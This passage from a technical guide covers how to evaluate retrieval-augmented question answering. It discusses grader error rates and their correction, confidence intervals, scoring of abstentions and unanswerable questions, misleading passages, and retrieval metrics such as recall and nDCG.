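Judges of factoid answers probably make fewer shared errors of this kind because they receive a gold answer. But if the gold answer is wrong or incomplete, they all tend to make the same mistake.

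### Nine graders compared with people who checked the facts

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues tested a grader designed for this problem, called FactForm, against eight others. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question alone, so the answer being graded cannot influence the evidence.
2. A second call condenses the results into a short note, or reports that they do not settle the question.
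3. The judge receives the question, the gold list, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. For example, it records whether the answer matches the gold list and whether the note supports it.
4. A program converts the form into a score from 0 to 1. A match with the gold list normally earns full marks. Otherwise the note decides, and the judge's own knowledge counts only if the note is silent. The judge's estimate of the chance that the answer is correct makes up 10% of the final score.

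The test used 998 answers from EVOUNA, a 2023 dataset. EVOUNA contains answers by five systems, including FiD and GPT-4, to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Half of the 998 answers are correct according to EVOUNA's own labels, which follow the gold lists. Feng and colleagues set their criteria for success in advance and stored all the scores before anyone labelled an answer.

People then labelled 400 of the answers. These were all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges that were given only the gold list, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest. Two people labelled each answer without seeing the gold list or any scores, and looked up the facts themselves. Their kappa was 0.85 on the random answers, 0.50 on the disputed ones and 0.74 overall. A third person settled the 44 disagreements. The final labels were 272 correct and 112 wrong, and the other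 16 answers were abstentions or impossible to decide.

The table gives the average error on wrong answers and on correct ones, weighted to represent all 998. For a grader that returns only 0 or 1, these are its false acceptance and false rejection rates. The balanced error is the average of the two, so it does not depend on how many answers are correct. A grader that accepted everything would have a balanced error of 0.5.

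| Grader | Error on wrong answers | Error on correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
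| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Exact match rejected too many correct answers and was barely better than accepting everything. The trained classifiers, BEM and PEDANTS, accepted far too many wrong answers and did worse than even containment.

FactForm's balanced error was 0.035 lower than the best LLM judge's (95% interval 0.019 to 0.050). It achieved this by rejecting fewer correct answers, but it accepted more wrong ones than the judge that returned only "correct" or "incorrect". It cost about four times as much, at $0.0034 per answer compared with $0.0008.

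FactForm's lead may not hold with other judge models, since all the LLM graders in the table ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison after switching to GPT-6.1 Terra. On the 285 labelled answers that FactForm and all three LLM judges had scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 and the judges' was about 0.05, though the intervals for the difference included zero. These answers were less disputed, because Terra often declined to grade when it had only the gold list.

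### Gaps in the gold list, and the case against outside evidence

One TriviaQA question asks for the largest city in Ohio, but its gold list contains only variants of "Cleveland". An LLM judge given only this list rejected the correct answer, "Columbus". FactForm accepted it because the Wikipedia note supported it.

Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 26 earlier EVOUNA answers that are labeled incorrect in the dataset but that people judged correct. A perfect grader would score each one 1. Judges with only the gold list averaged 0.29 to 0.34, and judges with retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78. A better prompt or a larger panel is unlikely to close this gap, because the answers do differ from the list.

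In the main test, FactForm's advantage came entirely from answers like these. On the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, FactForm's balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the LLM judges. On the answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the two-label judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 compared with 0.244. Matching against a gold list is difficult to improve on when the list is complete and up to date.

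The objection to FactForm is that outside evidence changes what the score measures. A grader that consults Wikipedia measures agreement with Wikipedia on the day of the search, rather than agreement with the dataset, as a judge with a gold list does. The human labels in this study were also based on factual correctness, which helps FactForm. By that standard, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were right, and about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

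For general knowledge, the factual standard is usually the one that matters, but a RAG system that answers from a fixed archive is meant to report what the archive contains. If Wikipedia dated the Port Ellery lighthouse to 1886, FactForm would accept both 1887, which matches the gold list, and 1886, which the harbour report contradicts. Scores could also differ between two runs because someone edited a Wikipedia page in between.

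An evaluator can avoid both problems by using outside evidence only to find rejected answers that may be correct. A person then checks those answers against the collection and corrects the gold list, as with pooled answers.

### How exact match reversed a choice between confidence rules

Grading errors can also mislead an evaluator choosing a system setting. Many systems estimate the probability that each answer is correct, and decline to answer when it is too low. Developers often use labelled answers to compare several rules for calculating this probability, and keep the rule with the lowest Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

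Feng and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B answer 300 questions and state how likely each answer was to be correct. They then used exact-match labels to choose between the stated probability and several alternatives, such as a curve fitted to past answers, and chose an alternative in all six combinations of dataset and generator. On 141 new answers, the chosen alternatives beat the stated probability by 0.239 when scored with exact-match labels, but were worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when scored with human labels.

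One of these answers shows how the reversal happens. The stated probability was 1.00 and the fitted curve lowered it to 0.72. The answer was correct, so the squared errors were 0 for the stated probability and 0.08 for the curve. Exact match marked it wrong because of its wording, which changed the squared errors to 1 and 0.52 and made the curve look better. Across the 141 answers, exact match made only false rejections, so all its errors favoured the less confident rule.

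If a system answered only when the probability was at least 0.8, the wrongly chosen rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 from users than using the stated probability would have, while blocking only about 8 more wrong ones.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 255 new questions. Selecting by exact match again produced a rule that was worse by human labels, but only by 0.017, and the interval included zero. The reversal is therefore well supported for the first set of answers, but its usual size is unknown.

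### Correcting accuracy for the grader's errors

If θ is the true accuracy of a system, the grader accepts a share se of its correct answers and a share 1 − sp of its wrong ones. The measured accuracy p is therefore

p = se × θ + (1 − sp) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

θ = (p + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose the judge from the labelling example (se = 0.92, sp = 0.95) accepts 72% of the answers in a new run. The corrected accuracy is (0.72 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.67 / 0.87, or 77%.

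An imperfect grader can make scores too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a weak system gives the grader many wrong answers to accept by mistake, and a strong one gives it many correct answers to reject. The two effects cancel when the true accuracy is (1 − sp) / (2 − se − sp), which is 38% for this judge. The raw score is too high below that accuracy and too low above it. For a judge with an se of 0.9 and an sp of 0.7, the raw score is too high for any system with a true accuracy below 75%.

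The grader's errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. With this judge, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.7 points if its error rates are the same for both systems.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when se + sp − 1 is small. On the EVOUNA answers, exact match had an se of 0.179 and an sp of 0.990, so the correction would divide by 0.169 and make any random error in the score about six times larger. It is better to replace a grader this poor than to correct its scores.

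A corrected score above 100% is also a warning. If the judge in the example accepted 95% of a system's answers, the formula would give 103%. That happens either by chance or because the judge's error rates on this system differ from those in the labelled sample.

### Calculating the margin of error

Even with a perfect grader, a score based on 400 questions would vary depending on which 400 the evaluator wrote. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of questions. For a score of 72% on 400 questions, the margin is 4.4 points. The correction for grader error divides this margin by 0.87, so the margin around the corrected score of 77% is 5.1 points.

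This still treats se and sp as exact, although they come from a limited sample of labelled answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues add a term for each. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the margin is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ ) / (se + sp − 1)

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled answers that were correct and wrong. With 200 labelled answers, of which 154 were correct and 46 wrong, the margin is 6.5 points. With 100 of each, it would be 7.0 points, because at high accuracy an error in se matters more than an error in sp. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, and then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

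If the 200 labelled answers were a random sample from the same run, the evaluator could ignore the grader and report the accuracy from the human labels, with a margin of only 5.8 points. The correction is more useful when the run has thousands of questions or when the same labels are used for several runs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that combines both sources. In its simplest form, the evaluator starts with the accuracy people measured on the labelled sample, adds the grader's score on the whole run, and subtracts the grader's score on the sample. If people accept 78% of the sample, and the grader accepts 74% of the sample and 72% of the run, the estimate is 76%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the run, for example in its share of correct answers. The formula with se and sp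 still works in that case, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

When the answers come from a more complicated sample, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random redraws of the data and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a bootstrap when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. Measured against people's labels, GPT-5.4 had an se of 61/70 and an sp of 91/94. Each of the 10,000 rounds redrew both figures as well as the data, so the final interval reflected the uncertainty in all of them.

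That study also resampled whole papers instead of single comments, because comments on the same paper are related. A RAG test set with several questions per document likewise needs to be resampled by document. If the retriever misses a document, all the questions about it may fail, so 400 questions about 40 documents give a less certain score than 400 questions about 400 documents.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

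Suppose that system A scores 77% and system B scores 73% on the same 400 questions. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin on the 4-point difference would be 6.0 points, and the evaluator could not tell which system was better. Because the questions are the same, however, those on which both systems got the same grade do not affect the difference, and the evaluator needs to look only at the others. If A alone was right on 36 questions and B alone on 20, the difference is 16/400, or 4 points, and its margin is

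1.96 × √(36 + 20 − 16²/400) / 400 = 3.6 points

The interval runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points, which narrowly favours A.

Shevtsova and colleagues compared two systems on the English questions in *RUMBA*. A simple retrieval system scored 65.5%, and a model that received the whole chat history scored 62.9%. They bootstrapped over questions, keeping the two systems' grades for each question together. The interval for the 2.5-point difference ran from −0.1 to 5.3, a margin of about 2.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a margin of 3.4 points.

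The table shows how the margins shrink as the number of questions grows. The last column assumes that the two systems get different grades on 14% of the questions, as A and B do in the example.

| Questions | Score of 72%, before correction | After correction (se 0.92, sp 0.95) | Difference between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 points | 10.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 400 | 4.4 points | 5.1 points | 3.6 points |
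| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 4,000 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A team that wants to detect 1-point improvements would need more than 4,000 questions, so looking for larger gains is more realistic for most private test sets.

Adding questions does not correct for a grader that treats the two systems differently. Suppose system C answers in a few words and system D in full sentences, and the grader accepts 95% of C's correct answers but only 85% of D's. It rejects 95% of the wrong answers from both. If C's true accuracy is 74% and D's is 78%, the measured scores are 71.6% and 67.4%. C appears to lead by about 4 points when it is 4 points behind, and with enough questions this false lead would be statistically significant in a paired test.

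Correcting both scores with the average se of 0.90 still wrongly puts C ahead of D, at 78% to 73%. Using each system's own se gives the true scores, 74% for C and 78% for D. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way with all of them.

A grader's error rates can vary a great deal with the style of the answers. Exact match wrongly rejected 42% of the correct answers from generators that Feng and colleagues had told to be concise, and 82% of the correct answers in EVOUNA. LLM judges are less sensitive to wording, but the evaluator should still measure se and sp separately for each system.

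People who don't have time to label a full sample for each system can start with the questions on which the two systems got different grades. In the comparison of A and B, that means reading both answers to 56 questions without knowing which system wrote which. They should also check a random sample of the other questions, because the grader may have rejected both answers when one of them was correct.

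## Scoring abstentions and unanswerable questions

A grader that can only return "correct" or "incorrect" has to mark "I could not find the year" as incorrect, just like the wrong answer "1902". But the wrong year can do more harm, because a user may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere as they would after an abstention.

This kind of grading also makes guessing the best policy. If the retrieved passages mention both 1886 and 1887 and the generator cannot tell which is right, picking one scores a point about half the time, while abstaining never does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when every grade is 0 or 1 and abstentions get 0, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. This still holds with retrieval whenever the search fails to settle the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit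 for abstaining. They argue that developers who tune models to such benchmarks teach them to guess.

Scoring abstentions properly starts with a third label besides "correct" and "incorrect", such as "not attempted" in SimpleQA's grading prompt. When Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each of the three labels, they disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300. Evaluators should check their own graders this way. In a trial run for *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) found that their abstention detector was failing silently and that its fallback would have marked every abstention as a wrong answer.

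### What each summary score assumes about errors

Suppose systems A and B are given the same 100 questions. A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35. In the table, *c*, *i* and *n* are the numbers of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and not attempted, and *N* is their total.

| Score | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 0.60 | 0.55 |
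| Coverage | (c + i) / N | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + i) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Penalised score, 1 point per wrong answer | (c − i) / N | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Penalised score, 4 points per wrong answer | (c − 4i) / N | −1.00 | 0.15 |
| Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses | i / (i + n) | 100% | 22% |

A has higher accuracy because accuracy gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. A gave five more correct answers and 30 more wrong ones, but the extra wrong answers don't affect its score.

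Accuracy on attempted questions does not penalize abstentions, so a system that answers one question correctly and abstains on the rest scores 1.00. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore argues that this score must be read together with coverage, the share of questions the system attempted.

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues suggest the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions, so a system cannot do well by abstaining on nearly everything. But they show that guessing raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold is actually even lower, at half the system's current F-score. System B, with an F-score of 0.67, would gain by guessing on any question where it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

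A penalised score lets the evaluator choose the cost of an error. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*k*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for 4 and 90% for 9. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold *t* instead and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

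With no penalty for wrong answers, A scores higher than B. The two tie when 60 − 40k = 55 − 10k, where the penalty k is one sixth of a point per wrong answer, and B scores higher at any larger penalty. A is therefore the better choice only for an organisation that would accept more than six extra wrong answers for each extra correct one.

The F-score and a penalised score can also rank models differently. Among the 2024 models that Wei and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.4 to 35.0. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-4o would have scored −22.6 and Claude −7.2, because GPT-4o attempted almost every question and Claude abstained on 35% of them.

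*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions that they answer from memory, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested. A penalised score should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

They call the last score in the table the hallucination rate. They also have a "partially correct" label, which counts as non-correct. In their 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a rate of 81%, whereas Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. The rate describes what a model does when it cannot give the right answer, and is a poor guide to how often users will see a wrong one. A system with 99 correct answers and one wrong answer also has a rate of 100%. Other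 evaluators use the same name for different fractions, so a published hallucination rate can be interpreted only if its denominator is given. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* it is the share of all questions answered wrongly, which would be 40% for A and 10% for B.

### Writing questions that the collection cannot answer

If the collection contains the answer to every question, the evaluator can count abstentions but cannot learn whether the system abstains when it should. The test set therefore needs some questions whose answers are not in the collection, and there are three common ways to make them.

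The simplest way to make a question unanswerable is to remove the evidence. For the lighthouse question, the evaluator would delete the harbour report and the town history, since both give 1887. Sometimes the evidence is already missing. Do Rosario and colleagues collected one web document for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer, and kept those 18 questions as a test of abstention. With this method, the generator may still know the answer from training, and the evaluator may overlook an unlabelled passage that contains it.

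Asking about events later than the collection reduces the first problem. The evaluator freezes the collection at some date and writes questions from documents that appeared afterwards. If the date is also later than the generator's training data, neither the collection nor the training data can supply the answer.

The third way is to write a false premise into the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist. Models gave unfounded answers to 33.4% of the questions about what a concept means, but only 16.2% of the questions about whether it exists, so questions that assume the concept exists are harder. The right response depends on the collection. If the Port Ellery archive records that the town only ever had one lighthouse, the system should reject a question about the second one. If the archive never mentions a second lighthouse, the system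 can say only that it found no record of one.

### Checking that the questions are unanswerable

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, built a test set from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The systems can search 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. A language model wrote 700 questions from those pages and 300 from 170 pages created after that date. One of the 300 asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the searchable pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

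Their checks would also suit a private archive, where the evaluator could hold back the most recent documents and write questions from them:

1. **Search for the answer.** Software retrieved old passages for each question and for the fact behind it, and a different language model rejected the question if those passages gave the answer. The researchers then reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. They found none that the old pages answered, but replaced 21 malformed ones, such as those that mentioned invented items.
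2. **Ask without passages.** In closed-book runs, GPT-OSS 120B got the highest score on the 300 questions, 19.8%. Its published training cut-off is June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so its correct answers were probably guesses based on older game rules. No other model did better, so there was no sign that any had learned the new pages. This comparison is rough, because models that attempt fewer questions have fewer chances to guess correctly.
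3. **Look for clues in the wording.** A filter rejected questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", or the name of a month. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the wording alone whether a question was answerable. After they removed every word that appears in a page title, its AUC was 0.57, close to the 0.5 of guessing.

With the title words left in, the AUC was 0.80, because the names of new items reveal which questions are unanswerable. This matters little for a system that has never seen the test set, but a developer who tuned a system on these questions could teach it to abstain whenever certain names appeared. Listing the banned words in the question writer's prompt did not help in a pilot, where it made the wording stiffer and raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73.

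### What counts as a correct abstention

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models with reasoning both on and off. On average, the models abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and on 56.4% when they received five passages. When they could request up to two more rounds of search, they abstained on only 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, which is missing from the old pages. After more searching, it found the page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same.

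The abstention rate means little without the share of answerable questions that the system attempts, since a system that always abstained would have an abstention rate of 100%. The table shows four of the configurations with five passages.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% |
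| Trust-Align 3B, trained to abstain | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning | 15.6% | 99.9% |

Trust-Align has the highest abstention rate of the four, but it refuses more than half of the questions it should answer. Neither rate depends on the number of unanswerable questions in the test set, whereas a single accuracy figure for the whole set would.

Responses that deny an item exists are hard to label. Asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and would therefore give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues do not count such denials as abstentions, because the item might have been added to the game after the pages were written, as it was. Under this rule, Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Counting denials as abstentions would raise these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%. The prompt did not warn the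 models that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether a warning would reduce denials. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two rules by giving denials their own label.

### Missing passages and misleading passages

A generator can also face passages that contain an answer, but the wrong one. In August 2026, Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The models received five passages per question, in four versions:

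- **Supportive:** gold passages only, repeated to fill the five places.
- **Degraded:** gold passages in three places, and two passages that the retriever ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- **Missing:** five highly ranked passages that lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one gold passage with its answer replaced by a wrong one, and four passages that lack the answer.

In one misleading passage, software replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer and left the rest of the text unchanged. Setiawan expected the models to answer in the first two versions and abstain in the last two. He compared three prompts and two additional checks that use the model's closed-book answer. The table gives the share of questions the models answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets.

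| Method | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: answer only from the passages | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Prompt: abstain if the passages are insufficient | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Prompt: reason about sufficiency, then decide | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Check: abstain if the answer differs from a confident closed-book answer | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
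| Check: abstain if a passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

An instruction to abstain almost eliminated answers when the evidence was missing, but the models still answered 41.6% of the misleading questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% gave the real answer. The two checks blocked most of the misleading cases but also many answers to supportive questions. The plain instruction to abstain also suppressed some answers to supportive questions, 45.8% of which had been correct.

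Setiawan counts any answer to a misleading question as a failure, even a correct one. This rule is harsh because the prompt restricted the generator to the passages, and one passage did contain an answer. Only the generator's parametric memory could have exposed the error, and closed-book accuracy on these questions was 12.0%. The 41.6% is better read as a measure of how much harm a false document can do to the system, and questions of this kind need a separate score.

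The result may not carry over to larger models, which Setiawan did not test. The misleading version covers only the 532 questions for which the software could make a clean replacement, and these were easier than the rest. In a sample of 200 replacements, 13% were broken, for instance because the new name belonged to the wrong category. Comparing a system's answers across the four versions can also help locate the cause of an error.

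### When the passages lack the answer but the generator knows it

If the retriever misses the harbour report but the generator still answers "1887" because the date was in its training data, evaluators disagree about how to grade the answer.

Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial RAG products three times on SimpleQA Verified. They deducted 4 points for each wrong answer. For the 18 questions whose documents lacked the answer, they counted any answer as an error, even a correct one, and deducted the same 4 points.

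| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Gemini gave an answer in 53 of the 54 trials on those 18 questions, and 33 of those answers were correct. Do Rosario and colleagues argue that the same behaviour would produce fabrications on private documents, where the generator's memory does not contain the correct answers, but they did not test this. Without the special rule for correct answers, Gemini's score would have been about 0.85 and OpenAI's about 0.87, so the penalty for ordinary wrong answers was enough to change which product came first.

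All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Their product was not instructed to decline, as the other two were, which makes its low rate of unsupported answers more notable. With only 18 questions, the gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI could easily be chance, but Gemini's difference from both is too large to be chance.

Other researchers accept answers from memory. Thakur and colleagues expect the generator to abstain only when the answer is in neither the passages nor its memory. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, take a position in between. They told models to reply "NO-RES" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models often answered anyway, sometimes correctly. They don't consider answering from memory a problem in itself, because a user may want both sources of knowledge, but it does break the instruction. With one document in the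 prompt, the chat version of Llama 2 7B replied "NO-RES" in only 30% of the cases where it should have.

Newer models follow such instructions much more closely. Thakur and colleagues gave six open models one retrieved passage per question and told them to use nothing else. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% when they could use their own knowledge. Many of those refusals were correct under the instruction, because the retrieved passage was the one the question came from for only 46% of the answerable questions.

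The grade should therefore depend on what the system was told to do. A law firm that needs a document to support every statement can forbid answers from memory and count them as errors. A general help service may prefer a correct answer from any source. The table shows how to grade each response when the passages lack the answer.

| Instruction to the system | Correct answer from memory | Abstention | Wrong answer |
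|---|---|---|---|
| Always give your best guess | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Answer only if you are more than 80% sure | 1 point | 0 points | −4 points |
| Answer only from the passages, and otherwise say that they lack the answer | Error, recorded as unsupported | Right response from the generator | Incorrect |
| Use the passages, and your own knowledge if they fall short | Correct | Right only if the generator does not know the answer | Incorrect |

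If the prompt does not mention the generator's own knowledge, the evaluator has no good reason to mark a correct answer from memory as an error. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, because a system cannot adapt to a penalty it has not been told about. By contrast, do Rosario and colleagues left the threshold out to measure how the products behave as sold.

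Under the third instruction, the generator can be right to abstain even though the system has failed, because the retriever missed an answer that the collection contains. For each question, the log should record whether the collection contains the answer and whether the retrieved passages do, so that the evaluator can tell these failures from other abstentions and regrade the run if the instruction changes.

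## Deciding whether the retrieved passages contain the answer

The quickest way to decide whether the retrieved passages contain the answer is to check whether they include a gold passage. But datasets rarely label every passage that contains the answer, so this check can miss answers in unlabeled passages, and these errors become more common as the retriever improves.

### Scores for a ranked list of passages

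Suppose the dataset lists two gold passages for the lighthouse question, one in the harbour report and one in the town history. The retriever returns the tourist leaflet first, the harbour report second and the town history fifth.

| Score | How to calculate it | Lighthouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit at k | 1 if at least one gold passage is in the top k, otherwise 0 | Hit at 3 = 1 |
| Recall at k | Gold passages in the top k, divided by all gold passages | Recall at 3 = 1/2 |
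| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first gold passage | 1/2 |
| nDCG at k | Credit for each gold passage, less for lower ranks, divided by the best possible total | nDCG at 5 = 0.62 |

The evaluator averages each score over all questions. Papers call the average reciprocal rank MRR. Many question-answering papers call the average hit score "recall", so it helps to check the formula before comparing published figures.

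The last score, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives a gold passage at rank *i* a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1), so passages at ranks 1, 2 and 5 get 1, 0.63 and 0.39. The lighthouse list totals 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. With both gold passages at the top it would total 1.63, so its score is 1.02/1.63 = 0.62. Some datasets grade passages instead of using a yes or no label. In *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), a passage that supports the whole answer or a major part of it gets 2, and one that supplies only a supporting detail, such as a date, gets 1.

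Reciprocal rank and recall can differ sharply for the same question. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a retrieval test on Indian knowledge systems, includes the question "What is Jatharagni?", for which annotators labelled 21 gold passages. BM25 ranked one of them first but found no others in its top 20, so its reciprocal rank was 1 and its recall was 4.8%. If one passage is enough to answer the question, the low recall does no harm. Recall also depends on how many passages the annotators labelled. For example, a question with nine gold passages cannot score above 56% at k = 5. For a factoid question that needs one fact, the most useful score is the hit at k, with k set to the number of passages the generator receives.

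Rank matters less here than in a search engine because the generator receives all k passages at once, as Chroma, a vector database company, argues in a 2024 technical report on chunking. Rank is still useful for deciding whether a larger k would help.

### Questions that need several facts

To answer "How old was the first keeper when he lit the lamp?", a system needs the year of the lighting and the keeper's year of birth. Suppose a test set has 100 such questions, each with two gold passages, and the retriever finds both passages for 50 questions, one for 30 and neither for 20. It finds at least one passage for 80% of the questions but both of the passages the generator needs for only 50%, and its average recall is 65%. *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (2021) reports the first two measures for HotpotQA, a set of questions that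 need two Wikipedia passages, and calls them passage recall and chain recall.

*More Context, Same Budget* (2026) uses only the strict version, which counts a search as a success only if it recovers every supporting passage. A search that finds all but one scores the same as a search that finds none. Reporting average recall as well shows how close the failed searches came to recovering the full set.

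To answer the keeper question, the generator needs the parish register for the year of birth and either the harbour report or the town history, which both give 1887. A plain list of gold passages does not work here, because requiring all three is too strict and accepting any one is too lenient. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by listing the facts that a question needs and, for each fact, every place where it appears. The retriever succeeds if the top k include at least one place for each fact.

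Coverage of this kind also seems to predict the final answer better than rank does. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for 15 text retrieval setups with the reports that language models wrote from the results. Scores that count how many of the needed points the documents cover predicted the reports' content better than scores that reward placing relevant documents near the top. The questions called for long answers, so the result may be weaker for factoid questions, most of which need only one or two facts.

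### Three tests of retrieval success

All of these scores require a decision about which passages count. Evaluators use three tests.

| Test | The retriever succeeds if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-passage match | The top k include a labelled passage | Misses unlabelled passages that hold the answer |
| Answer-string match | A passage in the top k contains a gold answer | Accepts chance mentions and misses other wordings |
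| Content label | A person or an LLM judge decides that the passages are enough to answer the question | Depends on the judge and its instructions |

Yuan and colleagues show how the first test fails. One question in their study is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34 of a report. The dataset labels only the chart on page 7, so returning page 34 counts as a miss.

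One study checked 420 questions about long documents with charts and tables. In its main sample, 19.5% of the questions had a copy of a needed fact outside the gold label. Among questions about financial reports, 14 of 26 did. The study then rescored four retrievers on the 46 questions that had a copy on another page. The table shows how often the top-ranked page passed each test.

| Retriever | Gold page | Contains the answer string | Any page with the evidence |
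|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.6% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| E5-base | 19.6% | 30.4% | 39.1% |
| ColPali | 37.0% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| ColQwen2 | 43.5% | 39.1% | 56.5% |

For questions whose answers also appear outside the gold pages, matching gold pages underestimated every retriever and made ColQwen2's lead over BM25 look like 24 points instead of 13. Over all 208 questions, most of which have no such copy of the answer, the scores were only 3 to 5 points too low. Errors in the dataset's page numbers lowered scores by another 5 to 10 points. Claude did the labelling, and two people independently rechecked 60 of the questions. They found copies for 4 of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled as having none, so the labels probably undercount copies.

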